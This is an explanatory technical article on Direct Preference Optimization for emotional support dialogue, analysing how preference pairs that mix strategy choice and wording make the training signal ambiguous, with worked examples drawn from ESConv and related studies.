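# Direct Preference Optimization for Staged Dialogue When Preference Pairs Mix Several Attributes

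## Preference training and dialogue that proceeds in stages

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) trains a language model on comparisons between outputs. Each training example, called a preference pair, contains a context (a prompt, or a dialogue so far) and two possible outputs, one labelled as chosen and the other as rejected. Training raises the probability of the chosen output relative to the rejected one. Developers usually apply DPO once a model can already do the task, to move it towards the outputs that people prefer.

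A preference label covers the whole output. This causes little trouble when two outputs differ in only one respect, such as politeness. In many dialogue tasks, though, a single turn involves at least two decisions. Someone comforting a distressed friend chooses a kind of move, such as asking a question, naming the feeling or suggesting a step, and then chooses the words. Two candidate turns can differ in the move, the words or both, and the label doesn't show which difference led to the preference. A pair whose outputs differ in more than one attribute is a mixed pair. Researchers disagree about how much harm mixed pairs do and how to remedy it. Most of their experiments concern emotional support conversation, in which a system tries to lower a person's distress by talking with them.

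### From a comparison to a loss

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) presented DPO as a more direct alternative to the established procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback. That procedure first fits a separate reward model to human comparisons, then trains the language model by trial and error to produce outputs that score well. DPO pursues the same objective without the separate reward model or the reinforcement learning.

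Both routes usually rest on the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 that also serves to rank chess players and sports teams. It assumes that every output $y$ for a context $x$ has a hidden reward $r(x,y)$, a single number, and that the probability of someone preferring $y_1$ to $y_2$ depends only on the difference between their rewards:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

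The logistic function $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability. Equal rewards give 50%, a reward difference of 1 gives about 73%, and a difference of 3 gives about 95%. Adding the same amount to the reward of every output for a given context changes none of these probabilities, so comparisons cannot determine the absolute level of the reward.

The step from here to DPO is a change of variables. Reinforcement learning from human feedback looks for a model $\pi$ that earns a high reward without drifting far from a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, a frozen copy of the model as it stood before preference training. A positive number $\beta$ sets the price of drifting. This problem has an exact solution, in which the best model multiplies each reference probability by $\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)$ and then rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. Solving that equation for the reward gives

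$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

where $Z(x)$ is the rescaling constant. $Z(x)$ is expensive to estimate, because it sums over every possible output. But it depends only on the context, and the two outputs of a pair share their context, so it cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other. What remains is the DPO loss. It is shortest to write with $g(y)$ for an output's gain, the amount by which its log-probability now exceeds the one the reference model gives it:

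$$g(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y\mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,g(y_w) - g(y_l)\,]\big)\Big]$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the model being trained, with weights $\theta$; $y_w$ is the chosen output (the winner) and $y_l$ the rejected one (the loser); and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over all pairs in the dataset. The margin, $\beta\,[\,g(y_w) - g(y_l)\,]$, is $\beta$ times the difference between the chosen output's gain in log-probability over the reference model and the rejected output's gain. The loss falls as the margin grows.

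Suppose $\beta$ is 0.1 and the reference model gives the chosen output a log-probability of −40 and the rejected output −28. At the start of training, the model and its reference are identical, so the margin is 0, $\sigma(0)$ is 0.5, and the loss is $-\log 0.5$, about 0.69. Later, the model gives the chosen output −35 and the rejected output −33. The chosen output has gained 5 and the rejected output has lost 5, so the margin is 0.1 × (5 − (−5)) = 1. Since $\sigma(1)$ is about 0.73, the loss is now about 0.31. The loss has fallen even though the chosen output is still less probable than the rejected one, because DPO uses the changes in their log-probabilities relative to the reference model rather than their final ranking.

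Pairs also differ in how strongly they affect the model. In the gradient (the direction in which training adjusts the weights), each pair's contribution is proportional to $\sigma(-\text{margin})$, which in the example drops from 0.5 to about 0.27. Training therefore gives much more weight to pairs that the model orders wrongly than to those it already orders correctly. Rafailov and colleagues found that a naive version without this weighting could cause the model to degenerate.

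The DPO derivation does not depend on what an output contains. An output can be a sentence or a strategy name followed by a sentence, and in either case its reward is a single number.

### Stages within a turn and across a conversation

Supportive dialogue has stages in two senses, and ESConv, the dataset used in much of this research, illustrates both. Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2021) built it for *Towards Emotional Support Dialog Systems* by having crowdworkers chat in pairs, one as a help-seeker and the other as a supporter. Of the 5,449 people who applied to be supporters, 425 passed the required tutorial and examination. The published set held 1,053 conversations with an average of 29.8 messages. The selection criteria favored conversations with signs of success, such as a drop in the seeker's reported distress, so the human choices in ESConv come mostly from conversations that went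 well.

Before writing each message, the supporter picked a strategy from a list of eight. All 14,855 supporter messages therefore have a strategy label.

| Strategy | What the supporter does | Share of supporter messages |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Asks about the problem, preferably in an open-ended way | 20.9% |
| Restatement or paraphrasing | Puts the seeker's account more concisely | 5.9% |
| Reflection of feelings | Names and describes what the seeker feels | 7.8% |
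| Self-disclosure | Shares a similar experience or emotion | 9.4% |
| Affirmation and reassurance | Points to the seeker's strengths and encourages them | 16.1% |
| Providing suggestions | Proposes a change without telling the seeker what to do | 15.6% |
| Information | Offers facts, opinions or resources | 6.1% |
| Others | Exchanges pleasantries, or does anything not listed above | 18.1% |

Within a turn, then, the stages are the choice of a strategy and the wording of a response. Liu and colleagues gave their models the same order of work by placing a marker for the strategy in front of each reply, so that a model generates the marker first and the words after it. Kang, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Can Large Language Models be Good Emotional Supporter?*, also treat the task as a strategy drawn from the context, followed by a response drawn from the context and the strategy. With $s$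 for the strategy and $a$ for the response, the probability of the whole output is a product:

$$P(s, a \mid x) = P(s \mid x)\; P(a \mid x, s)$$

Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so the DPO margin for such an output splits into a strategy term and a response term.

The choice of strategy and the wording of the reply both affect the person seeking support. Liu and colleagues had people chat with two versions of a model, one that chose its own strategies and one that drew them at random in the dataset's proportions. The first version won 56 of 100 comparisons overall and lost 36. Kang and colleagues asked annotators to rate ChatGPT's replies for how satisfied the seeker would be, and 16.7% fell below the acceptable mark. Supplying the human supporter's strategy cut this to 3.8%. The remaining failures occurred even though ChatGPT had the strategy that the human chose. In at least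 one further case, ChatGPT received a strategy from outside and wrote a reply that did not carry it out.

The stages of a conversation are exploration (finding out what the problem is), comforting (showing empathy and understanding) and action (helping the seeker do something about it). Liu and colleagues adapted them from the psychologist Clara Hill's theory of helping skills. Hill's middle stage was insight, in which the helper leads a person to new self-understanding. Liu and colleagues replaced it with comforting because reinterpreting someone's behaviour is risky for an inexperienced supporter. The order is a guideline. Supporters in ESConv ask more questions early and make more suggestions later, while the share of comforting strategies stays fairly constant.

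These longer stages matter for preference pairs because they help determine which strategy is good at a given moment. A suggestion in the second message, before the supporter knows what is wrong, may be a bad choice however kindly phrased. In the test sets of Kang and colleagues, questions fall from 24.8% of replies in the exploration stage to 7.0% in the action stage, while suggestions rise from 8.4% to 24.4%. Part of that contrast comes from the labelling method, which assigned each reply to a stage based on the strategies used in neighbouring messages.

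ESConv makes two simplifications that affect every model trained on it. First, it assigns one strategy to each message, although supporters who wanted to use several strategies could send several messages in a row. *Emotional Supporters often Use Multiple Strategies in a Single Turn* (2025) reports that this was common. Second, ESConv models peer support, not therapy. *Before and After ChatGPT* (2026), a review of emotional support systems, judged the dataset insufficient for the full range of strategies that counselling needs.

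### One turn, four possible outputs

*DecoupledESC* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) includes an ESConv conversation in which a model gets the first of the two decisions wrong. The seeker is ashamed of having no motivation to finish work assignments, and the supporter has offered general encouragement. The seeker agrees that some hard work could bring the motivation back, then asks whether the supporter does anything to stay motivated. The human label for the next turn is self-disclosure, which fits because the seeker has just asked about the supporter's own habits, but the model chose to ask a question.

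Zhang and colleagues label an output's strategy (s) and response (r) as positive (P) or negative (N), which gives four cases for this turn. The wordings below are illustrative and do not come from the dataset.

- **PsPr**, a good strategy well worded. *Self-disclosure:* "I do, because I've had weeks like that too. I pick one small job to do before breakfast, and the rest of the day feels less heavy after it."
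- **PsNr**, a good strategy badly worded. *Self-disclosure:* "Me? I write a to-do list every night. It's really not that hard."
- **NsPr**, a bad strategy well worded. *Question:* "It sounds tiring to want the motivation back and not find it. What were your mornings like when getting up was easier?"
- **NsNr**, a bad strategy badly worded. *Question:* "I understand how you feel. Why can't you get motivated?"

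The PsNr reply answers the seeker but belittles them, while the NsPr reply is warm but does not answer their question. Zhang and colleagues worked with three psychologists to define such errors. A strategy mismatch occurs when the supporter chooses a strategy that does not suit the seeker's state. Wording errors include a lack of empathy, a change of emotional tone before the supporter has acknowledged the current one, and impersonal stock phrases like the opening of the NsNr reply.

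The code separates strategy from wording less cleanly than it appears to. A response can only be good as a way of carrying out some strategy, so "well worded" in NsPr means a good question, and no phrasing would turn that question into the answer the seeker wanted. Changing the strategy also changes nearly all the words, so pairing PsPr with NsPr holds the judged quality of the wording constant, but not the text.

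With that caveat, comparing PsPr with PsNr isolates the response, and comparing PsPr with NsPr isolates the strategy. PsPr against NsNr is a mixed pair in which both differences favour the same output. PsNr against NsPr is a mixed pair in which they conflict, and it is not obvious which output an annotator should choose. For example, it is unclear whether a discouraged person would prefer a curt answer or a kind question.

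### Scoring the choice of strategy

Comparing remedies requires a measure of how well a model picks strategies, and the common measures treat the human label as the right answer. For each strategy, precision is the share of the model's uses that match the label, and recall is the share of the labelled cases that the model reproduces. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of the two, so it is low whenever either is low. *Q*, the macro F1, averages the eight F1 scores with equal weight. *Q_W*, the weighted F1, weights each score by how often its strategy occurs in the human labels. Because paraphrasing is rare, a model that never paraphrases loses more on *Q* than on *Q_W*. Zhao, Sui and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Strategy Optimization Makes Large Language Models Better Emotional Supporter*, report both, as do Zhang and colleagues.

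Scores on these measures are low compared with those on most classification tasks. In Kang and colleagues' experiments, random choice scored 12.21 out of 100 on Q, and a model fine-tuned to choose strategies scored about 21. The scores are surely low partly because each label records only what one supporter did, and at many points in a conversation another strategy would have worked as well. Liu and colleagues had other trained supporters review 2,545 of the labels and revised 139, but the reviewers were checking for incorrect annotations, not for acceptable alternatives.

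A model can also be wrong in a lopsided way, by falling back on one or two favourite strategies. Preference bias, *B*, measures this. Kang and colleagues compute it by reusing the Bradley-Terry model, this time with strategies as the competitors. Let $w_{ij}$ be the number of times the model predicts strategy $i$ when the human label is $j$; each such case counts as a win for $i$ over $j$. Every strategy starts with a preference strength $p_i$ of 1, and repeated updates adjust the strengths until they fit the record of wins:

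$$p_i^{\text{new}} = p_i \cdot \frac{\sum_j w_{ij}\,e_{ji}}{\sum_j w_{ji}\,e_{ij}}, \qquad e_{ij} = \frac{p_i}{p_i+p_j}$$

Here $e_{ij}$ is the chance of strategy $i$ beating strategy $j$ at the current strengths. Unlikely wins therefore push a strength up the most, and unlikely losses pull it down the most. After the last update the strengths are rescaled to sum to 8, which makes their average $\bar p$ equal to 1. A strategy with a strength above 1 is one that the model favours beyond what the labels warrant. B is the standard deviation of the strengths over the $N = 8$ strategies:

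$$B = \sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i-\bar p)^2}$$

B is the typical distance of a strategy's strength from the average. It is 0 when all eight strengths are equal and about 2.65 when one strategy has all the strength. For LLaMA2-70B, an open model from 2023, the strengths ranged from 0.48 (self-disclosure and information) to 1.88 (affirmation), which gives a B of 0.47. A 2023 version of ChatGPT had a strength of 4.49 for affirmation and a B of 1.38. *HEART* (2026), a benchmark with its own list of 15 strategies, also found that several families of models use a narrower set of strategies than human supporters do.

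B can change independently of the accuracy scores. Correct predictions cancel out of the fitted strengths, so B reflects only the pattern of the errors. A model that ignored the dialogue and drew strategies at random, in the same proportions as the human labels, would have a B close to zero and an accuracy close to chance. A fall in B is therefore an improvement only if Q and Q_W do not also fall.

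The measure also inherits ESConv's rule of one strategy per message. When *Emotional Supporters often Use Multiple Strategies in a Single Turn* let models combine strategies in a reply, they still favoured some strategies, but none dominated as one had in Kang and colleagues' results. Some of what B records as a fixed preference may come from forcing a model to name only one strategy.

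## What the training objective leaves undetermined

Zhang and colleagues argue that mixed pairs make DPO's objective ambiguous and can even make it work against the developer's intentions. They say that training harms the model's choice of strategy when the rejected output is a good strategy badly worded (PsNr), and harms its wording when the rejected output is a bad strategy well worded (NsPr). Algebra is enough to check most of this, because the margin of a staged output splits exactly into two parts. The split supports their claim about wording, but not their claim about strategy as stated.

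### One margin, two terms

Assume that the model writes the strategy first and the response after it, as models trained with strategy markers do. Written out in full, the margin $m$ of a pair is then the sum of a strategy term and a response term:

$$m = \underbrace{\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(s_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(s_w\mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(s_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(s_l\mid x)}\right]}_{\text{strategy term } m_s} + \underbrace{\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(a_w\mid x,s_w)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_w\mid x,s_w)} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(a_l\mid x,s_l)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_l\mid x,s_l)}\right]}_{\text{response term } m_r}$$

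The strategy term is positive when training has moved the model towards the chosen strategy and away from the rejected one. The response term does the same for the wording, with each response judged given its own strategy. The loss is $-\log\sigma(m_s+m_r)$, so it depends on the two terms only through their sum. Three very different models can therefore have the same loss on a pair in which the chosen output is better in both respects:

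| Strategy term | Response term | Margin | Loss | Gradient weight | Change in the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 2 | 0.127 | 0.119 | Better choice of strategy, wording as before |
| 0 | 2 | 2 | 0.127 | 0.119 | Better wording, choice of strategy as before |
| 3 | −1 | 2 | 0.127 | 0.119 | Better choice of strategy, worse wording |

With a split of (3, −1), the model has moved towards the worse wording, and its loss is no higher for it.

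These differences matter in conversation because the model must choose a strategy before it writes the reply. A strategy term of $m_s$ multiplies the odds of the chosen strategy against the rejected one by $\exp(m_s/\beta)$. For example, if $\beta = 1$ and the reference model gives the two strategies equal probability, a strategy term of 2 makes the chosen strategy about seven times as likely as the rejected one, while a term of 0 leaves the odds even, however much the wording has improved.

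The derivative of the loss is the same with respect to both terms, $-\sigma(-m)$, so further training on the same pair does not favor the neglected term. At a margin of 2, this derivative is −0.119. If the response term of −1 had a loss of its own, its gradient weight would be $\sigma(1)$, about 0.73, or six times as much. In the joint loss, a large strategy term shrinks the gradient on both terms, so training does less to correct the wording.

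Although the two terms have equal weight, how much each one changes also depends on how easily the model can alter the probabilities involved. With $\beta$ at 0.1, a term of 2 requires a relative shift of 20 units of log-probability. Two forty-token replies can produce that shift with an average change of a quarter of a unit per token, while a one-token strategy marker would have to produce nearly all of it alone. This suggests that the response will often account for more of the change, but the loss does not guarantee this.

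The ambiguity comes from the pairs in the dataset, not from DPO in general. If the comparisons covered every combination of strategy and response, joint DPO would have a single optimum and therefore a single correct split. Real datasets contain only one or two comparisons per context, so how the model ranks the remaining combinations depends on what it has learned elsewhere.

### Four kinds of pair

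Under the split, each way of pairing the outputs in the motivating example has a separate answer. In that example, self-disclosure was the good strategy and asking a question was the bad one.

| Chosen | Rejected | Effect through the strategy term | Effect through the response term |
|---|---|---|---|
| PsPr | PsNr | None: the term is always zero | Favours the better wording |
| PsPr | NsNr | Favours the better strategy | Favours the better wording |
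| PsPr | NsPr | Favours the better strategy | Makes a good response less likely |
| PsNr | NsPr | Favours the better strategy | Favours the worse wording |

When PsPr is paired with PsNr, both outputs begin with the same strategy in the same context. Suppose training has raised the probability of self-disclosure from 0.1 to 0.3. This adds log 3 to the scores of both the chosen and the rejected output, and the subtraction removes it. The strategy terms cancel exactly at every stage of training, so their gradients cancel too, and rejecting PsNr does not directly lower the probability of its strategy. Zhang and colleagues' claim that such pairs train the model against good strategies is therefore wrong as a description of the loss, at least when the strategy comes first.

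They may still have seen a real effect. These pairs carry no information about which strategy to choose, so training on them gives no signal to reduce a model's existing tendency to ask questions. The strategy and the response also share one set of weights, so an update aimed at the wording can also change the choice of strategy, in a direction the label does not control. Either explanation would fit their experiment on pair types, in which models trained on PsPr–PsNr pairs had more preference bias than models trained on PsPr–NsNr pairs.

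**PsPr against NsNr.** Training on this pair moves both the strategy term and the response term in the right direction, but the objective doesn't determine how much of the margin each supplies. Suppose the model learns the strategy quickly, and its strategy term reaches 3 while its response term is still 0. The gradient weight is then 0.047, compared with 0.5 for a response pair that the model has not begun to learn. The weight on learning the wording is therefore about a tenth of what it would be if the strategy term were also still 0.

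**PsPr against NsPr.** The label is right because a question was the wrong strategy here. Lowering the probability of asking a question would be enough to fit the label. But the response term also contains the probability of that warm question given that the model has decided to ask one, and DPO lowers this too. If the model still asks a question in the same situation, it is now less likely to ask it well. The damage may also spread to contexts where a question would be right. Zhang and colleagues describe this harm to response learning, and the algebra supports their account. The size of the harm depends on how much of the margin comes from the strategy term.

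**PsNr against NsPr.** One of the two terms must favour the worse option, whichever output the annotator chooses. If the annotator thinks strategy matters more and picks the curt self-disclosure, DPO raises the probability of curt wording for self-disclosures. If the annotator picks the other output, DPO improves the wording but raises the probability of the wrong strategy.

This argument assumes that the model generates the strategy before the response. If the model wrote the response first and then named its strategy, the log-probability would split into $\log\pi(a\mid x)+\log\pi(s\mid x,a)$. In a PsPr–PsNr pair, the two strategy probabilities would no longer cancel because they would be conditioned on different responses. Training could then make the model less likely to label a badly worded self-disclosure as self-disclosure. This would be an error in naming the strategy rather than choosing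 it, because the response would already be written. Dividing each output's log-probability by its length would also prevent the cancellation, because the shared strategy would have more weight in the shorter output.

### From two stages to several attributes

The same problem arises without any stages. Suppose that two attributes matter, such as the fit of the strategy and the warmth of the wording, and that the reward is a weighted sum of them:

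$$r = w_1 f_1 + w_2 f_2, \qquad P(\text{first output wins}) = \sigma(w_1 d_1 + w_2 d_2)$$

where $f_1$ and $f_2$ measure the attributes and $d_1$ and $d_2$ are the differences between the two outputs. Imagine a dataset in which every pair differs by (1, 1), so the output with the better strategy is also warmer, and in which the better output wins 88% of the time. Since $\sigma(2)$ is 0.88, the weights must add up to 2. Nothing else follows. Weights of (1, 1), (2, 0), (0, 2) and (3, −1) all predict the observed win rate, and a million more pairs of the same kind would only measure the sum more precisely.

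The candidates make different predictions when one reply is better on one attribute and worse on the other. For a pair that differs by (1, −1), with a good strategy worded coldly against a bad strategy worded warmly, weights of (1, 1) give the good strategy a 50% chance of being preferred. Weights of (2, 0) give it an 88% chance, and weights of (0, 2) give it 12%. A model that generates its own replies will have to make such choices even if its training data contained none.

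Adding pairs that differ by (1, 0) removes the ambiguity. If the output with the better strategy wins 73% of these, $w_1$ must be 1, because $\sigma(1)$ is 0.73. The weights sum to 2, so $w_2$ is also 1. In general, the data determine all the weights when the differences between outputs span the space of attributes. With two attributes, two kinds of pair suffice if neither difference is a multiple of the other.

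A single label restricts the weights far less than a win rate does. *Tie training can make DPO/RLHF-trained AIs generalize better*, an online post about preference learning, describes a strict preference as placing the weights only on one side of a plane, whereas a tie between two outputs places them on the plane itself. This is one reason why training on pairs of equally good outputs can help determine the weights.

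When most pairs mix attributes and only a few isolate one, the data may identify the weights in principle but still measure them poorly. For example, if 9,800 of 10,000 pairs differ by (1, 1) and 200 by (1, 0), with the win rates above, the standard error is about 0.03 for the sum of the weights but about 0.16 for $w_1$, because only the 200 isolating pairs give separate information about $w_1$. With 20 isolating pairs, the standard error of $w_1$ rises to 0.5, and the data can hardly rule out that the strategy is worth nothing.

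When the data don't determine the weights, the training procedure does. Gradient descent on a linear model that starts from zero can only move the weights along the attribute differences in the training pairs, so with (1, 1) pairs it ends at (1, 1), an even split. That split depends on how the model represents the attributes. If it represents warmth at three times the scale, each pair differs by (1, 3), and gradient descent stops at weights of (0.2, 0.6). The strategy then contributes 0.2 to the margin and warmth contributes 1.8. Warmth now accounts for 90% of the margin, even though the human preferences and the loss are unchanged. Language models are not linear like this, but how they divide the margin among attributes probably also depends on which attributes are easiest for them to adjust.

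### When the data favour an attribute that should not count

In *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026) study a case where, unlike those so far, one of the attributes deserves no weight. They divide the features of an output into relevant ones, which determine how good it is, and spurious ones, such as length or formatting, which only correlate with quality in the training data. They assume that changing a spurious feature while holding the relevant ones fixed doesn't change human preferences. An ideal model would therefore give spurious features no weight, but they show that DPO generally gives them some, even with unlimited data.

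Their analysis uses a model whose log-probabilities are linear in the features, so that DPO becomes logistic regression on feature differences. Let $d$ now be the vector of differences, chosen minus rejected, and fold $\beta$ into the weights $w$, so that the margin is $w\cdot d$. While margins are small, the gradient weight $\sigma(-m)$ is close to $\tfrac12-\tfrac{m}{4}$. Training comes to rest when the average of this weight times $d$ is zero, which gives

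$$\Sigma\, w = 2\mu, \qquad \mu = \mathbb{E}[d], \qquad \Sigma = \mathbb{E}[d\,d^\top]$$

The same equation describes a least-squares fit that tries to bring every pair's margin as close as possible to 2. With one relevant feature (1) and one spurious feature (2), the spurious weight is

$$w_2 = \frac{2\,(\Sigma_{11}\,\mu_2 - \Sigma_{12}\,\mu_1)}{\Sigma_{11}\Sigma_{22}-\Sigma_{12}^2}$$

The numerator contains both mechanisms that Moya and colleagues identify. The part with $\mu_2$ is mean bias, which arises when chosen outputs have more of the spurious feature on average. The part with $\Sigma_{12}$ is correlation leakage, which arises when the spurious difference varies together with the relevant one, so that the spurious feature receives some of the weight meant for quality.

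Two small datasets, invented for illustration, show each mechanism alone. Let the spurious feature be length, and let the better output win every time.

| Half the pairs differ by (quality, length) | The other half by | Mean length difference $\mu_2$ | Joint variation $\Sigma_{12}$ | Weight on quality | Weight on length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) | (2, −1) | 0.5 | 0 | 1.2 | 0.4 |
| (2, 1) | (1, −1) | 0 | 0.5 | 1.33 | −0.67 |

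In the first dataset, chosen outputs are longer on average, so the model learns a positive weight on length. In the second, chosen and rejected outputs have the same average length, but the model still learns to penalise length. This is because the shorter output is the chosen one in pairs that are close in quality, so a length penalty raises their margins. Leakage can therefore produce a length penalty that comparing average lengths would not reveal.

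Mean bias is easy to find in emotional support data. In the response pairs that Zhang and colleagues built, the chosen responses average 125 characters and the rejected ones 84. Some of the extra length probably expresses empathy, so the difference isn't wholly spurious. But a model can lower its loss on these pairs partly by writing longer responses.

Moya and colleagues' theorem requires $\Sigma$ to be invertible, which rules out a dataset whose pairs all differ by (1, 1). For that dataset, the denominator above is zero and more than one set of weights fits the data. In the cases the theorem covers, the data determine a single set of weights, but those weights generally give credit to the wrong feature. Mixed pairs in dialogue can have either problem.

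The theorem also holds only "generically", meaning outside a set of special cases. One important special case is when annotators follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly and respond only to quality. The true weight on quality, with zero on length, then reproduces every win rate and so minimizes the full DPO loss. Mean bias and leakage cancel each other here. The datasets in the table are different because their better output always wins, however slight its advantage, whereas Bradley-Terry annotators would sometimes prefer the worse output when the two are close. Spurious weight at the optimum therefore depends on a mismatch between the labels and the Bradley-Terry model, as well as on correlations. Real annotators surely deviate from the model somewhat, but how much is an empirical question.

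Training may also stop before any cancellation is complete. At the first step, the update to each weight is proportional to its feature's mean difference $\mu$, so the length weight grows immediately if winners tend to be longer. Moya and colleagues trained for 15,000 steps on simulated labels that depended only on the relevant features. The spurious weights rose above the predicted value, then drifted down, but were still above it at the end. The researchers attribute the gap to margins that had grown too large for the small-margin approximation. The downward drift would also be expected if the true optimum were near zero and training had not yet reached it.

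A limit on the size of the weights has a similar effect, because spreading weight over two correlated features achieves a given margin with smaller weights overall. In another simulation, Moya and colleagues imposed such a limit and reversed the correlation at test time. Accuracy stayed just below chance with up to 50,000 training pairs.

Collecting more preference pairs from the same source reduces only one of the two parts of the error. That part comes from estimating the weights from a finite sample, and it shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of pairs. The other part, which more pairs don't reduce, is the gap between the best weights for the training distribution and the best weights for the situations where the model is later used. This gap is harmless if those situations resemble the training data, because a spurious feature that still accompanies quality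 still predicts it.

They found the same pattern in networks that do not satisfy the linear assumptions. A small neural network trained on simulated pairs scored about 25% when the spurious correlation was reversed, well below the 50% expected from guessing. Increasing the number of training pairs from 2,000 to 128,000 did not change its score. This was a severe test, because the shortcut feature had much less noise than the relevant ones. They also trained Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small language model, to recommend one of two hotels. Price, distance and star rating determined the right answer, while building age, lobby size and similar details had a correlation of 0.99 with it. The model was right 92% of the time on data like its training data, 74% when the correlation was absent and 64% when it was reversed. Both experiments used synthetic data with correlations far stronger than most real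 ones, so the results establish that the effect exists beyond linear models but do not measure its size in dialogue.

The follow-up paper *Selective Tie Learning* (Moya, Matlia et al., 2026) splits the margin into a core part and a spurious part, much as the chain rule splits it into a strategy term and a response term. It measures reliance on spurious features by the average square of the spurious part. The parallel is incomplete because the strategy and response terms both deserve weight in a support conversation, so a developer cannot simply aim to bring one to zero.

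### Disagreeing annotators and falling probabilities

Two other weaknesses of DPO are easy to confuse with the one described here, and cleaner pairs would not necessarily cure them.

Annotators may disagree about how much each attribute matters. Half might care mostly about getting the right strategy and half about warmth. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany et al., 2025) studies populations made up of such types, each with its own reward function. It takes the average reward across people as the natural goal for a single model and shows that DPO does not generally maximize it. With enough data, DPO ranks outputs by their Borda count, the probability that a randomly chosen annotator prefers an output to a randomly drawn alternative from the dataset. This ranking matches the ranking by average reward when everyone shares one reward function, but when people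 differ, it depends on which alternatives the developer sampled.

One of their examples has two equally common types of people and three possible outputs:

| Output | Reward for type A | Reward for type B | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| $y_1$ | 6 | 3 | 4.5 |
| $y_2$ | 1 | 9 | 5 |
| $y_3$ | 4 | 4 | 4 |

$y_2$ has the highest average reward, but it wins only 50.2% of direct comparisons with $y_1$. Type B's preference is slightly stronger than type A's, with a reward difference of 6 against 5, but the logistic function turns both into near-certain choices that almost cancel out. Against $y_3$, however, $y_1$ wins 57% of the time and $y_2$ only 52%, so $y_1$ gains on $y_2$ as $y_3$ appears more often in the dataset. Raising $y_3$'s share of the sampled outputs from 2% to 4% is enough to make DPO prefer $y_1$, even with infinite data.

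The same flattening can favour an output that nobody strongly prefers. Shirali and colleagues give an example in which a third of readers strongly prefer long summaries, a third strongly prefer short ones, and a third slightly prefer medium ones. The medium summary has the lowest average reward but the highest Borda count. They found comparable reversals when they estimated rewards from Pew Research Center opinion surveys, including a question to 5,101 people about buying an electric car.

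Shirali and colleagues prove that no method can recover the average reward from anonymous comparisons. Knowing that two comparisons came from the same person is enough for an approximate correction. If annotators of every type label every pair, an exactly correct DPO-style loss exists, but it can use only the pairs on which all types agree, so it discards much of the data. Pairs that differ only in strategy would make it clearer what people disagree about, but they would not remove the disagreement.

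The remaining weakness is that the margin can grow while both outputs become less likely, because it depends only on the difference between their gains. If the log-probability of the chosen output falls by 5 and that of the rejected output falls by 25, the margin at $\beta = 0.1$ is 2 and the loss is again 0.127. The lost probability goes to outputs outside the pair, and the label contains no information about those.

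This can happen inside the strategy term too, even with only eight strategies. Suppose the model initially gives self-disclosure a probability of 0.30, asking a question 0.40, and the other six strategies 0.30 combined. After training, these become 0.20, 0.05 and 0.75. The strategy term is positive, at 1.67 for $\beta = 1$, because the probability of asking a question fell by a larger factor than that of self-disclosure. Yet the model now chooses self-disclosure, the preferred strategy, less often than before, and three quarters of the time it chooses a strategy that wasn't in the pair.

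## Training strategy and response together

Ambiguity in the margin does not by itself justify training strategy and response separately. A strategy reaches the seeker only through the reply, so its value depends on how well the model can put it into words. Joint DPO trains one model on the strategy and response as a single output, so every comparison affects both decisions. Under ideal conditions, this determines whether the model should attempt a strategy it often carries out badly, which labels on strategies alone cannot do.

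### How the joint optimum credits a strategy

DPO has a single optimum when the preference data cover every possible output, annotators follow the Bradley-Terry model with one shared reward $r$, and the model can represent any probabilities over outputs. This optimum multiplies each output's reference probability by $\exp(r/\beta)$ and rescales the results to sum to one. Rafailov and colleagues proved that expressing rewards through a model in this way loses no information about them that could be learned from comparisons.

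Adding up the optimum's probabilities over all the replies that could follow a strategy $s$ gives the probability of the strategy itself:

$$\pi^*(s\mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(s\mid x)\,e^{V(s)/\beta}, \qquad V(s) = \beta \log \sum_a \pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid x,s)\,e^{r(x,s,a)/\beta}$$

$V(s)$, the soft value of the strategy, lies between the average reward of the reference model's replies under that strategy and the reward of the best one. In *From r to Q*, Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024) derived the same relation for single tokens, the word fragments that a language model produces one at a time. They argue that this relation lets DPO do some credit assignment, working out how much each early choice contributed to the final result.

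Suppose two strategies are equally likely under the reference model, and $\beta = 1$. Strategy A leads to an excellent reply (reward 2) 10% of the time and a useless reply (reward 0) the other 90%. Strategy B always leads to a decent reply (reward 1).

| Output | Reference probability | Reward | Probability × $e^{r}$ | Probability at the optimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, excellent reply | 0.05 | 2 | 0.369 | 17% |
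| A, useless reply | 0.45 | 0 | 0.450 | 21% |
| B, decent reply | 0.50 | 1 | 1.359 | 62% |

The optimum gives B a probability of 62%, although A has the best reply. After training, when the model uses A, it writes the excellent reply 45% of the time instead of 10%. This raises A's expected reward from 0.2 to about 0.90, which is still below B's 1. A developer who ranked strategies by their best replies would have picked A, which would have served seekers worse with this model.

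The example also determines how the margin splits between strategy and response. When A's excellent reply is compared with B's decent one, the margin at the optimum is the difference in reward, which is 1. The soft values are 0.49 for A and 1 for B, so the strategy term is −0.51 and the response term is 1.51. Training should make A less likely relative to B, even though A's reply was chosen, because the model seldom carries out A this well. A negative strategy term therefore does not always mean that training has gone wrong.

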